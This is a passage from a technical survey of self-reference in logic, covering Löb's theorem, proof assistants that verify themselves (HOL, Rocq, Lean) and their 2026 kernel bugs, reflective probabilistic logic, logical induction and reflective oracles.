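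Artemov also excludes the trivial program, arguing that a selector must come from a genuine mathematical argument. He points out that defenders of Con(PA) also use informal judgement when they reject contrived consistency formulas that PA can prove. That is a fair reply, but it means that his claim rests on informal judgement as well as on the formula PA proves. Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, makes this precise without taking sides. A theory T has a selector proof of the consistency of a theory W exactly when T proves "if T is consistent, then W is consistent". When W is T, this is a tautology. The result also sets a limit, since PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA + Con(PA).

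Anton Freund objected that a selector proof does not serve the purpose for which Hilbert wanted a consistency proof. Suppose PA proves a Π₁ sentence, such as "no sequence of moves topples the tower". Using Con(PA), one can infer that the sentence is true, because a counterexample would give a contradiction in PA. Artemov's series does not support this inference within PA. Freund added that Hilbert hoped for a proof in a theory weaker than PA. In *Provability of Consistency* (2019), Artemov replied that Freund's mathematics was correct but that his account of Hilbert's aims was a later reconstruction.

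Freund's objection matters for machines, whatever Hilbert intended. Artemov writes that his result removes a supposed logical barrier to self-verifying artificial intelligence. But a machine can check whether a given derivation ends in 0 = 1 by reading its last line. It needs a consistency statement for the derivations it has not yet seen. PA proves only that, for each of these, there is a proof that it does not end in 0 = 1. Concluding that none of them does requires uniform reflection, which PA lacks.

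### Reasoning with explicit proofs

Artemov's work on consistency grew out of an earlier and less disputed idea, the *logic of proofs*, which he developed in the 1990s from a suggestion by Gödel. It replaces □φ, "there is a proof of φ", with t : φ, "t is a proof of φ". For any particular t and φ, PA proves

t : φ → φ.

For any particular t, PA proves the conditional "if t is a proof of φ, then φ", because a program can check whether t is a proof of φ. If t is a proof, PA proves φ, and the conditional follows. If t is not a proof, PA proves that it is not, and the conditional holds because its first part is false. Löb's theorem does not apply, because it concerns □φ → φ, where □φ means "there is a proof of φ", and PA cannot rule out that only a non-standard element serves as the proof.

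The logic has operations that build new proofs from old ones, so that several introspection principles return in explicit form:

| Principle | With K | With explicit proofs |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Kφ → φ | t : φ → φ |
| A4 | K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ) | s : (φ → ψ) → (t : φ → (s · t) : ψ) |
| A6 | Kφ → KKφ | t : φ → !t : (t : φ) |

Here s · t is the proof obtained by applying modus ponens to s and t, and !t is a proof that t is a proof of φ. A7 also has a counterpart, because if t is not a proof of φ, PA can prove that it is not. Together with K and A3, these principles are inconsistent.

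Here the counterpart of the knower sentence is a sentence β equivalent to "t is not a proof of β", for some particular t. If t were a proof of β, PA would prove both β and its negation. So if PA is consistent, t is not a proof of β, and PA can verify this by checking t. That verification gives a proof of β other than t. Mr. X can therefore know β after all, as long as he does not rely on t.

A robot that stores its proofs can use t : φ → φ to get from "t proves that this plan works" to "this plan works". A message that a proof exists is not enough unless it includes the proof. PA proves the conditional for each particular t, but the general version, ∀x (x : φ → φ), is equivalent to □φ → φ, which by Löb's theorem PA proves only if it proves φ.

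## Type theories and proof assistants that describe themselves

The notation t : φ is also basic to *type theory*, where it means that the program t has the type φ. A type describes what a program takes in and gives back, as in "function from whole numbers to whole numbers". Type theory also treats each statement as a type, and any program of that type counts as a proof of the statement. Several proof assistants (programs that help people write and check formal proofs) are based on this idea, including Agda, Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq). Since programs can process the code of other programs, such a language can also describe its own proofs.

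### Proofs as programs

| Statement | A proof of it is |
|---|---|
| A → B | a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B |
| A ∧ B | a pair: a proof of A and a proof of B |
| A ∨ B | a proof of A or a proof of B, with a label for which |
| ∀x A(x) | a function that turns any x into a proof of A(x) |
| ⊥ (falsehood) | nothing, since this type has no members |

The negation ¬A is the type A → ⊥, and modus ponens is applying a function to an argument. Suppose the robot has stored a proof a of On(dotted, black) and a proof r of the law that if x is on y, then y is not on x. The four-line proof that the black block is not on the dotted one then becomes the program r(dotted, black, a).

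Every program in such a language must terminate. A program that only calls itself never produces a result, so it could have any type, including ⊥, and the theory would be trivial. This is why the logical paradoxes appear in type theory as infinite loops.

### Why there is no type of all types

Stating something about every type requires a type whose members are types. Per Martin-Löf's first type theory, from 1971, had a type of all types, including itself. Jean-Yves Girard soon showed that the theory was inconsistent.

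Girard's paradox concerns orderings in which no chain of elements descends forever. One ordering is shorter than another if it fits below some element of the other. If a theory has a type of all types, it has a type Ω of all these orderings. Under the relation "shorter than", no chain in Ω descends forever, so Ω is one of its own members. But every ordering A in Ω is shorter than Ω, because each element of A can be matched with the ordering of the elements below it, and all of those orderings are shorter than A. Ω is therefore shorter than itself, so the chain Ω, Ω, Ω, ... descends forever.

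*Universes* prevent this. They are numbered types of types, each a member of the next. The orderings of types in universe 0 form a type in universe 1, so Ω is no longer among the orderings it contains.

Universe levels resemble Tarski's levels but are easier to work with. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) describes how a definition in Lean can contain universe-level variables, which get particular values each time someone uses the definition. Lean also makes an exception for statements, which stay in the lowest universe, Prop, even if they generalise over types from higher ones.

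### Quotation and evaluation

Let □A now be the type of code for programs of type A. A member of □A is a syntax tree, which records how a program is put together. Since programs of type A are proofs of A, □A corresponds to "A is provable". Quotation turns a finished program of type A into a member of □A. Evaluation turns code into a value, so an evaluator for A has the type □A → A.

That type is an instance of the reflection principle. By Löb's theorem, a language that contains an evaluator for A already contains a program of type A. An evaluator for every type would include one for ⊥, so the language would be inconsistent. nLab's *Löb's theorem* puts the result in programmers' terms: no total language in which the theorem holds can have a self-interpreter. ("Total" means that every program terminates.)

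In *Löb's Theorem*, Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein (2016) use an imaginary extension of Python to explain how □ differs from an evaluator. They write a function that returns a type φ equivalent to □φ → X, or "if this sentence is provable, then X", using the same technique that lets a program print its own text. The function finishes because □ only needs the text of φ. They then replace □ with an evaluator, which gives Curry's sentence, "if this sentence is true, then X". This version never finishes, because it has to evaluate φ before it can find out what type φ is.

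### Löb's theorem in Agda

The same paper represents small languages as data inside Agda and proves Löb's theorem about them. The first language has two ways of forming types, A → B and □A, and one way of forming programs, a constructor called Löb that turns code of type □X → X into code of type X.

Gross and his co-authors show that the language is consistent by interpreting it in Agda. Function types become Agda's function types, and □A becomes Agda's type of code for A. The interpretation of Löb(f) is the interpretation of f, applied to the code Löb(f). Agda accepts this definition, although Löb(f) appears on both sides, because the interpretation runs only on f, which is a smaller piece of code, and passes Löb(f) along as data without running it.

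With ⊥ and a type that has one member added, a few more lines of Agda prove four facts about the language:

- It has no code of type ⊥, since the interpretation would turn such code into a member of Agda's empty type.
- It has no code of type ¬□⊥, its own consistency statement. That type is □⊥ → ⊥, so Löb would turn the code into code of type ⊥.
- It does have some code, so the other facts are not true just because the language is empty.
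- It does not have an evaluator for every type.

This shows that Löb's theorem is safe to assume, but does not prove it. A second version derives the theorem in about a hundred lines by assuming that the language has types that refer to their own code. Given f of type □X → X, let H be a type that one can convert into □H → X and back.

The proof follows the same steps as the one for PA, but each step is now an operation on code. Quoting a piece of code corresponds to condition D3, and applying one piece of code to another corresponds to D2. Given code for H, these operations produce code for X, which f turns into a member of X. The operations and f together form a program of type □H → X, which converts into a program h of type H. Converting h back and applying the result to the code for h gives a member of X.

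A third version constructs H instead of assuming it, and here types cause a difficulty that Gödel's numbers do not. The self-referring type needs a template with a hole. The hole is filled with code for the template, which itself has a hole for code for a template, and so on, so the template's type would be infinitely long. Pairing each template with a description of its hole solves this, because all such pairs have the same type. The program unpacks the pair and would return a dummy value if the hole had the wrong shape, but this never happens. The construction still assumes a built-in function that adds a level of quotation. Gross and his co-authors leave it to others to build that function from ordinary data types.

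### Recursion that waits one step

*Guarded type theory* has a rule of almost the same form that is useful for writing programs. It adds an operator ▷, "later", where ▷A is the type of values of A that become available one step from now. The rule is

(▷A → A) → A.

One may define a value of type A by assuming that it will be available one step later. For example, an endless list of numbers consists of a number now and the rest of the list later. A function that puts 0 in front of the list that arrives later has the required type, so the rule yields the endless list of zeros. The rule does not allow the useless definition "the list that equals itself", because it would need the list now.

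The rule is safe because one can interpret every type as a series of approximations, one for each stage 0, 1, 2 and so on. At stage 0, ▷A has one trivial member, whatever A is. At stage n + 1, it has the members that A had at stage n. A function from ▷A to A therefore produces a value at stage 0 from the trivial member, then uses that value to produce one at stage 1, and so on. Since ▷⊥ has a member at stage 0 and ⊥ has none, there is no function from ▷⊥ to ⊥, and so no general way to remove a ▷.

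Types may also refer to themselves, as long as the reference is under a ▷. Let κ be equivalent to ▷κ → π. If κ holds now, it also holds later, so π follows. This proves κ → π, and hence ▷κ → ▷π. To conclude κ, Curry's argument needs ▷κ → π, which follows only if we also have ▷π → π. In that case π follows, as the rule allows. The blog post *Löb's theorem is almost Y combinator* (2016) makes the similar point about □ that the proof of Löb's theorem closely matches the derivation of the Y combinator, a standard way of defining recursive functions.

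Bailitis notes that in program verification, one uses the rule to prove that a property holds now while assuming that it holds later, at a lower "step index". But ▷ counts steps and does not refer to code or proofs. A robot could use ▷ to reason about a control program that runs forever, but not to state what the robot itself cannot prove.

### A self-interpreter for a language that always terminates

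In 2016 Matt Brown and Jens Palsberg published a self-interpreter for F_ω, which seems to contradict the above. F_ω is a typed language in which every program terminates. Their interpreter is written in F_ω and turns typed code for any F_ω program back into that program.

Computer scientists had a standard reason for thinking that a terminating language cannot have an evaluator for its own programs. If it had one, let f(x) be eval(x)(x) + 1, and let c be the code of f. Then f(c) = f(c) + 1, which no number satisfies. The argument fails if code is typed, because x would have to be code for a function that accepts x itself, so f has no type.

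Löb's theorem does not apply either. Gross and his co-authors asked Brown about this and concluded that the F_ω interpreter sorts code by the types themselves and has no separate syntax for types. Without that syntax, one cannot write a type that mentions its own code, so there is no H.

The interpreter does not prove that F_ω is sound. A program of type □A → A proves soundness only if □A consists of code for programs of type A. If □A were defined as A, the function that returns its input unchanged would also have this type. F_ω cannot state the condition on □A, because its types cannot mention individual programs. The proof that F_ω programs terminate has to come from a stronger theory.

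### HOL: add an axiom or remove one

The systems people use for serious work have gone much further in describing themselves. HOL, or higher-order logic, is the logic of a family of proof assistants that includes HOL Light and HOL4. It has types, but its proofs are derivations rather than programs. In HOL Light, only a kernel of about 400 lines can create objects of type "theorem", so a mistake elsewhere should not produce a false theorem.

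Harrison (2006), in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, used HOL Light to check a detailed model of that kernel. Since HOL cannot prove its own consistency, he proved two neighbouring results:

- HOL with one extra axiom proves that HOL is consistent.
- HOL proves that HOL without its axiom of infinity is consistent.

The extra axiom asserts that some collection is large enough to interpret HOL, with room for the natural numbers, the sets of natural numbers, the sets of those sets, and so on. HOL cannot prove that such a collection exists, but ordinary set theory proves it easily. Without the axiom of infinity, every type can be finite, so the natural numbers provide enough room. Harrison could use nearly the same proof for both results.

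Harrison argues that the second result covers most of what could go wrong, even though it may look too weak to matter. Almost all the bugs in HOL systems had to do with renaming variables. For example, a function might accept a truth value x and return a different variable, also called x, of an unspecified type. If one carelessly specifies that type as "truth value", the two variables merge and the function returns its input. A bug like this leads to a contradiction whether or not there are infinite sets. However, Harrison's model leaves out definitions and treats the kernel's code as mathematical functions, which ignores some features of the programming language OCaml.

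*Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, by Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, covers definitions and does not need the extra axiom. It proves in HOL4 that everything HOL derives is true in every model based on a suitable set theory. HOL can prove this soundness statement about itself without conflicting with Löb's theorem, because getting from "true in every model" to "true" requires a model that matches the real world of HOL's types, and HOL cannot prove that one exists. Kumar and colleagues also found several errors in an older formal semantics for ProofPower, another HOL system.

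They also wrote a kernel in the programming language CakeML and proved that it follows the rules. Kumar (2016) designed it to run on a verified CakeML compiler. Åman Pohjola and Gengelbach's *A Mechanised Semantics for HOL with Ad-hoc Overloading* later extended this formalisation, nicknamed Candle, to a version of HOL in which one symbol can have several definitions. In 2022 Candle became a complete proof assistant, verified down to its machine code.

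Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, supplied the missing model by assuming a large cardinal, an infinite set far bigger than HOL needs. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes this assumption as simpler than the earlier work's assumption that HOL contains a model of set theory. For one statement φ at a time, Fallenstein and Kumar's program shows that φ means the same inside the model as outside, then proves "if φ is provable, then φ" in HOL4. Löb's theorem does not block these proofs, because "provable" here means provable without the large cardinal.

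### Rocq: assume that computation terminates

The Rocq kernel mainly checks that a program has the type its author claims. Types can contain calculations, so if a function expects a list of length 2 + 3 and receives one of length 5, the kernel must compute the sum before accepting the list. Sozeau, Forster and colleagues (2024) report about one critical bug a year in this kernel in *Correct and Complete Type Checking and Certified Erasure for Coq, in Coq*.

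MetaRocq (formerly MetaCoq) describes Rocq's type theory in Rocq and contains a type checker with a proof that it accepts exactly the programs it should. The proof has one large, documented gap. It assumes without proof *strong normalisation*, the claim that every calculation on a well-typed program ends.

Rocq cannot prove this postulate, strong normalisation, for a theory as strong as its own. If every calculation ends, a program of type ⊥ would reduce to a finished value of type ⊥, and one can see from the rules that there are none. Strong normalisation therefore implies consistency, and the second incompleteness theorem rules out a proof of that in Rocq.

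The checker described in *Coq Coq Correct!* (2020) also left out Rocq's module system and one of its ways of handling universes. By late 2025, Rocq's package list included MetaRocq 1.4 for Rocq 9.0.1. This version has verified *erasure*, which strips types and proofs from a program so that it can run. According to MetaRocq's documentation, its tests run erasure on the verified checker and on the erasure program itself.

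### Lean: a second checker and an unfinished proof

Lean's kernel is written in C++. Carneiro's Lean4Lean is a second checker, written in Lean, that can check all of Lean's main mathematical library and takes 20 to 50 per cent longer than the C++ kernel. A second checker is useful even without a correctness proof, because it is unlikely to contain the same mistakes.

The correctness proof was far from complete in March 2024. Carneiro had shown that typing is preserved when one adds assumptions or substitutes a program for a variable in another. He had not shown that each program has only one type, apart from differences that calculation removes. His earlier work had claimed this as a theorem, but the proof contained an error. It sorted derivations into numbered stages and needed a substitution involving stages i and j to stay within the larger of the two, but the result can reach stage i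 + j. Carneiro now lists the claim as a conjecture, and the proof that the checker is correct needs it in some form.

The same earlier work had proved that Lean is consistent if set theory with certain large cardinals is consistent. The error does not affect that result, but the result does not cover some features of Lean 4, including *nested inductive types*, such as a tree in which each node holds a list of trees.

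| Work | What it proves | What it assumes or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Harrison, first result | HOL is consistent | A collection with room for all HOL's types |
| Harrison, second result | HOL without infinity is consistent | Nothing beyond HOL |
| Kumar and colleagues | HOL's theorems are true in every suitable model, and a kernel follows HOL's rules | That such a model exists |
| Fallenstein and Kumar | If HOL proves φ, then φ | A large cardinal |
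| MetaRocq | A checker accepts exactly the well-typed programs | Every calculation ends |
| Lean4Lean (March 2024) | Basic facts about typing | Uniqueness of types, and the checker's correctness |

### False proofs in 2026

In the summer of 2026, several people got Lean to accept false theorems. The Lean (2026) release notes for 22 July describe a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. Only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it. The bug did not affect comparator, Lean's recommended tool for checking proofs from untrusted sources.

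The next bug was worse. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (skybrian) reports that on 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of falsehood, and Lean's developers had a fix within an hour. The kernel had failed to check part of a nested inductive type, a feature Carneiro had listed as outside the old consistency proof. According to Lean's notes for 28 July, comparator did not catch this bug. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026), posted to a security mailing list on 2 August, shows how a flaw involving nested inductive types leads to a proof of 0 = 1 with no added axioms.

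These bugs are mistakes in the kernel, the program that implements Lean's type theory, and none of them shows that the theory itself is inconsistent. A proof of the theory's consistency would not have prevented them, but a finished proof that the kernel follows the theory should have.

### The test statements as types

Type theory can express all four test statements about its own code, and what it can prove about them matches the results for PA. Take the robot's ignorance of whether the striped block is on the floor. If T is "the striped block is on the floor", the statement is

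¬□T ∧ ¬□¬T.

Gross and his co-authors use this form to say that a system leaves a question undecided. Because types have codes, one can also quantify over all literals about the block. Agda can prove such statements about a small language by interpreting the language twice, once with the block on the floor and once with it elsewhere. The small language cannot prove them about itself, for the same reason PA cannot.

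The soundness statement is the evaluator. A stronger language can have an evaluator for a weaker one, as Agda does here. The knower sentence becomes a type H that one can convert into ¬□H and back. This is the H of the Agda proof with ⊥ in place of X. H behaves like Gödel's sentence and causes no contradiction. Replacing □ with an evaluator gives the liar sentence, and the attempt to define it never ends.

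### What one still has to trust

A verified kernel still runs on a compiler, an operating system and a processor. Harrison has no answer for someone who doubts all of these, and he knew of a gap in his own system, since OCaml let programs alter strings that the kernel relied on. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a few lines of Lean that appeared to prove the theorem by exploiting an error in a function that cuts up strings, although Lean's kernel had no soundness bug.

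Kumar and colleagues suggest that a verified prover could one day check the correctness proof of its own code. They concede that this would not be conclusive, since a broken prover might accept a wrong proof of its own correctness. Having a different system check the proof too is better, because two unrelated programs are unlikely to produce the same false theorem by accident. Harrison could do this by exporting his proof to Isabelle/HOL.

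This protection is weaker against someone who is looking for bugs. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* reports that the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture passed both Lean and an independent checker, Nanoda. The proof exploited a bug in Lean and a different bug in Nanoda.

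## Replacing assertion by probability

In every framework so far, a system either accepts a sentence or does not, whereas probabilities allow for degrees. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász argued that although a language cannot contain its own truth predicate, it can describe its own probabilities to within any margin of error one chooses. One of their objections to truth-value gaps, given in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), is that nothing limits how many sentences have no value. When a system describes itself, these include many useful sentences as well as paradoxes. A probability carries more information than "undefined", and most claims that matter in practice are uncertain.

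### Right to within any error

Pr(φ) is the probability that the robot assigns to φ, and P⌜φ⌝ is the term for that number in the robot's own language. The probabilities are *coherent* if one can spread a total weight of 1 over the models of the robot's theory so that, for every φ, Pr(φ) is the weight of the models in which φ is true. Theorems then have probability 1, contradictions have probability 0, and Pr(φ) = Pr(φ ∧ ψ) + Pr(φ ∧ ¬ψ).

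*Walkthrough of Definability of Truth* explains why these three conditions should also be enough for coherence. The proof builds a theory by going through all sentences in order. Whenever the earlier choices leave a sentence undecided, the procedure adds it or its negation at random, using the sentence's probability under Pr given those choices. The resulting theory is complete and contains φ with probability Pr(φ). Readers of the walkthrough concluded that the proof also needs the condition that equivalent sentences have the same probability.

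Coherent probabilities can still be wrong about themselves. For example, a robot could give φ probability 1 and give "P⌜φ⌝ = 1" probability 0. The obvious way to exclude this is to require, for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

if a ≤ Pr(φ) ≤ b, then Pr(a ≤ P⌜φ⌝ ≤ b) = 1.

No coherent assignment satisfies this. Christiano and his co-authors therefore use strict inequalities:

if a < Pr(φ) < b, then Pr(a < P⌜φ⌝ < b) = 1.

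The robot can now know each of its probabilities to a million decimal places, but it need not know any of them exactly. Conversely, the principle implies that if the robot gives any positive probability to a ≤ P⌜φ⌝ ≤ b, then a ≤ Pr(φ) ≤ b.

### "My probability is below 0.7"

The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence G for which the robot's theory proves

G ↔ P⌜G⌝ < 0.7.

Two cases lead to a contradiction:

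- Suppose Pr(G) > 0.7. By the principle, the robot is certain that P⌜G⌝ > 0.7. It is then certain that G is false, so Pr(G) = 0.
- Suppose Pr(G) < 0.7. The robot is then certain that P⌜G⌝ < 0.7, and therefore certain of G, so Pr(G) = 1.

So Pr(G) is exactly 0.7. The robot cannot be certain of this, because it would then be certain that G is false, and Pr(G) would be 0. It is certain that P⌜G⌝ lies between 0.699 and 0.701, and between any closer bounds on either side of 0.7. Since G is the claim that P⌜G⌝ is below 0.7, the robot gives probability 0.7 to P⌜G⌝ being slightly below 0.7, and probability 0.3 to its being 0.7 or slightly more.

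The same argument works with 1 in place of 0.7. The resulting sentence, "my probability is below 1", is the knower sentence β if knowing means being certain. Its probability must be 1, so the robot is certain of β although β is false. The robot's error about its own probability is smaller than any ordinary positive number.

We can check the introspection principles by reading Kφ as Pr(φ) = 1. A3, A4 and A5 follow from coherence. A7 holds because, if Pr(φ) is below 1, the robot is certain that Pr(φ) is below 1. A2 holds too, because if the robot gave positive probability to "P⌜φ⌝ = 1, but φ is false", then Pr(φ) would have to be 1, which leaves no probability for φ being false. Only A1 and A6 fail, and β is a counterexample to both. The robot's error about its own belief in β is now infinitesimal, which is much easier to accept than the error that seemed a good reason to avoid combining A2,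 A5 and A7.

*Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (2022) describes a choice that theories of truth face between *factivity*, the counterpart of A1, and *necessitation*, the counterpart of Perlis's rule. KF rejects necessitation, while a theory called FS rejects factivity. For probability, factivity seems the natural one to give up, because a theorem should have probability 1 but people can be certain of things that are false.

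### Why such probabilities exist

The idea of the existence proof is easiest to see for G alone. Suppose the robot is certain that P⌜G⌝ is within any margin of error, however small, of some number x. It must then give G probability 1 if x is below 0.7 and probability 0 if x is above 0.7. If x is exactly 0.7, the robot's information doesn't settle whether P⌜G⌝ is slightly below 0.7, so the robot can give G any probability from 0 to 1.

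The graph of these answers runs along height 1 up to x = 0.7, then drops vertically to 0 and stays there. The diagonal, where the robot's probability for G equals x, crosses the vertical part at height 0.7. If the robot knew its probabilities exactly, the only possible answer at x = 0.7 would be 0. The graph would then have no vertical part, and the diagonal would not meet it.

The full proof treats all sentences at once. For each coherent assignment Q, let R be the set of all sentences a < P⌜φ⌝ < b that are true when P stands for Q. The proof maps Q to the set of coherent assignments that give every sentence in R probability 1. This set is never empty, because the robot's original theory does not mention P, so a model of it can be extended by letting P stand for Q. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then gives an assignment that belongs to the set it is mapped to, and so satisfies the principle.

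Kakutani's theorem requires a graph that includes all its edge points, like the one with the vertical part. The strict inequalities ensure this because if a number lies strictly between a and b, so do all numbers close enough to it. This isn't true if the number may equal a or b.

### What the robot cannot believe about its probabilities

The principle describes the robot from outside. An *inner* version would be a single sentence in the robot's own language stating that the principle holds for every φ, a and b. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves that any coherent assignment satisfying the outer principle gives probability zero to the conjunction of the inner version and the assignment's own coherence.

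A short proof uses the sentence β and assumes that coherence includes giving theorems probability 1. Suppose the robot's probabilities are coherent and the inner version holds. If P⌜β⌝ were below 1, the inner version would give "P⌜β⌝ < 1" probability 1. That sentence is equivalent to β, so P⌜β⌝ would be 1, a contradiction. Coherence and the inner version together therefore imply that P⌜β⌝ is 1, and hence that β is false. But the robot is certain of β, so it assigns probability 0 to coherence and the inner version both holding.

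The post also states, without proof, that some coherent assignment is certain of its own coherence and of the inner version but violates the outer principle. A robot with this assignment would be certain that it gives β probability 1 while giving it 0. A robot is better off satisfying the outer principle, which makes it right about its own probabilities, than the inner version, which only makes it believe that it is right.

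A weaker inner version allows a small error ε. If P⌜φ⌝ lies between a and b, the robot must be more than 1 − ε sure that P⌜φ⌝ lies between a − ε and b + ε. The outer principle makes the robot certain of this for each particular φ, a and b, but it is again difficult to state the principle for all of them in one sentence. A commenter on the post recalled that Christiano had proved this impossible for small enough ε, but did not remember the details.

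Generalisations cause trouble even when they are about one probability. For each number n, the robot is certain that P⌜G⌝ differs from 0.7 by less than 1/n. Yet it gives a probability of at most 0.3 to the sentence "for every n, P⌜G⌝ differs from 0.7 by less than 1/n", because that sentence implies that P⌜G⌝ is exactly 0.7, and therefore that G is false.

### Ranges instead of numbers

Catrin Campbell-Moore's *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* avoids infinitesimal errors by returning to Kripke's approach and extending the construction that Halbach and Welch used for necessity. Each possible situation comes with weights that give the probability of the others from there. Roughly, "φ has probability at least r" becomes true once φ is true in situations with a total weight of at least r, and false once φ is false in situations with a total weight of more than 1 − r.

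At stage 0, G has no truth value in any situation, so no weight counts for or against it. "G has probability at least 0.7" therefore has no value either, and neither does G at the next stage. In the least fixed point, we can say only that G's probability is between 0 and 1. Campbell-Moore also follows Stern and uses a truth predicate to state principles of introspection. The robot is then certain that φ has probability at least r if it is *true* that φ has probability at least r, and G never meets this condition.

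Christiano and his co-authors assign G an exact probability, though the robot can know it only approximately. Campbell-Moore assigns G only a range of probabilities, but her construction keeps to the ordinary natural numbers. An exact probability is more useful for decisions, since a range from 0 to 1 doesn't help the robot decide whether to bet on G.

### Prices that no trader can exploit

No real robot can have coherent probabilities, because it would have to give every theorem probability 1 from the start. A robot that has not yet calculated a distant digit of π should give "this digit is a 7" a probability of about 0.1, and revise it after doing the calculation. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm whose probabilities improve day by day in this way.

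"Logical Induction" treats probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents corresponds to a probability of 0.7. A slow prover lists theorems. By day n, for example, it may have listed all theorems of PA with proofs of at most n characters. Traders see the prices and place orders each day.

The value of a trader's shares depends on which unsettled sentences are true. Its possible gains and losses each day therefore cover every assignment of truth values consistent with the theorems listed so far. A trader *exploits* the market if, over time, its greatest possible loss stays below some fixed amount while its greatest possible gain grows without limit. A market is a *logical inductor* if no efficient trader exploits it. A trader is efficient if a program can compute its strategy for day n in time polynomial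 in n.

Traders' orders must also change continuously as prices change. A trader without this restriction could buy the sentence "this sentence's price today is below 50 cents" whenever its price is below 50 cents and sell it otherwise, so it would trade at every price. If its orders change gradually from buying to selling, there must be a price at which it does neither.

The algorithm uses this to set its prices. It combines more and more traders into one, with a limit on how much each can lose. On day n it searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whichever sentences are true, so the total gain over all days never exceeds one dollar. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist. Unlike the existence proof for coherent probabilities, this method gives prices that a computer can in principle calculate.

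### What a logical inductor learns about itself

Because its theory can describe programs, a logical inductor also assigns prices to sentences about its own prices. Take any sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … that a program can list efficiently. If the price of φₙ on day n is clearly between a and b, the price of "today's price of φₙ is between a and b" approaches 1 as n grows. If the price of φₙ is clearly outside those bounds, the price of that claim approaches 0. These are approximate versions of A6 and A7.

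The counterpart of G is a sequence of sentences, one for each day n, of the form "my price on day n is below 70 cents". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices of these sentences approach 70 cents. Each sentence is true or false, because its price on day n is a definite number that anyone with enough computing time can check. The price ends up so close to 70 cents that no efficient trader can predict which side it will fall on. As the days go on, the proportion of true sentences in the sequence keeps returning arbitrarily close to 70 per cent.

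A logical inductor also learns to trust its later prices. Today's price for a sentence φ approaches the price it expects φ to have on any chosen later day, so it does not expect the price to move in a particular direction. Conditional on φ later having a price above p, it already gives φ a probability of about p or more.

This trust needs an exception. Let φ be the sentence "my price for φ on that later day will be below 50 cents". If the later price is 50 cents or more, φ is false, so a high later price is no reason to believe it. The theorem therefore replaces the sharp condition "above p" with a weight that rises gradually from 0 to 1 just above p. The inductor can then trust its later prices in general and still recognise exceptions such as φ.

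The result is less definite for the consistency of PA. For any computable function f, the probability assigned to "PA has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols" approaches 1 as n grows. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that an algorithm could also achieve this by assuming consistency until someone finds a contradiction. But their algorithm also learns to assign low probability to the consistency of theories in any efficiently listed sequence of inconsistent theories, however long the proofs of the contradictions are. The probability of "PA is consistent", with no limit on proof length, converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, because PA neither proves nor disproves it.

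All these guarantees concern the long run. One could set the prices arbitrarily for the first million days and still have a logical inductor, so the criterion guarantees nothing about any particular day, including whether the inductor is right about its own price for a given sentence that day. This is a serious gap for a robot that must determine today whether it is sure where the striped block is. Garrabrant and colleagues add that the algorithm wastes resources and does not choose what to think about, and they call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

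### Programs that ask what they will do

A robot can try to predict another robot by running the other's program. If the second robot predicts the first in the same way, neither calculation ends. In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano introduced *reflective oracles*, which prevent this regress.

An oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult while it runs. Programs may also use random numbers, so each possible output has a probability. A query asks whether a given program, on a given input, produces a given output with probability above p. That program may consult the same oracle. A reflective oracle always answers "yes" if the probability is above p and "no" if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. Some programs never finish, so the probabilities of their outputs add up to less than 1. For these, the oracle answers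 as if the missing probability were divided among the outputs.

Consider a program that does the opposite of what the oracle predicts:

1. Ask whether this program outputs "move" with probability above 1/2.
2. If the answer is "yes", output "wait". If it is "no", output "move".

Let r be the probability that the oracle answers "yes", so that the program outputs "move" with probability 1 − r. If 1 − r were above 1/2, the oracle would always answer "yes" and the program would never output "move". If 1 − r were below 1/2, the oracle would always answer "no" and the program would always output "move". Both cases are contradictory, so r must be 1/2. If the threshold is 0.7 instead of 1/2, the oracle must answer "yes" with probability 0.3, and the program outputs "move" with probability 0.7, the same probability as G.

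A program can estimate a probability to any precision by repeatedly querying the oracle about which half of an interval contains it. To contradict the oracle, the program would need the exact value, which the random answers prevent it from finding. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) show in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that some reflective oracles are *limit-computable*, extending an earlier proof for programs with two possible outputs. This means that an ordinary program can produce a series of guesses that converge on the oracle's behaviour. But one can't tell from the guesses how close they are, a limitation that logical induction shares.

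### Players who predict each other

Reflective oracles help with a problem in game theory that Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed in 1993. Kalai and Lehrer showed that players in a repeated game learn to predict each other if their beliefs contain a *grain of truth*, meaning that each player gives positive probability to what the others actually do. It is hard to find a wide class of strategies that includes the best responses to beliefs about that same class, because a strategy that takes account of every strategy in a class tends to be more complicated than any of them.

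Narrow classes are easy to find. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, one such class contains, for each t, the strategy "cooperate until round t or until someone defects, then defect forever". A player who is unsure which of these strategies the other is using has a best response that is also in the class. But this works only for a single known game.

Wyeth and colleagues take all strategies that a program can carry out with access to one reflective oracle. The class contains every computable strategy, since a program need not consult the oracle. It also contains best responses to any reasonable beliefs about the class. They prove two main results:

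- If the players know the game and repeat it forever, players who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule come to play an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain much by changing strategy alone.
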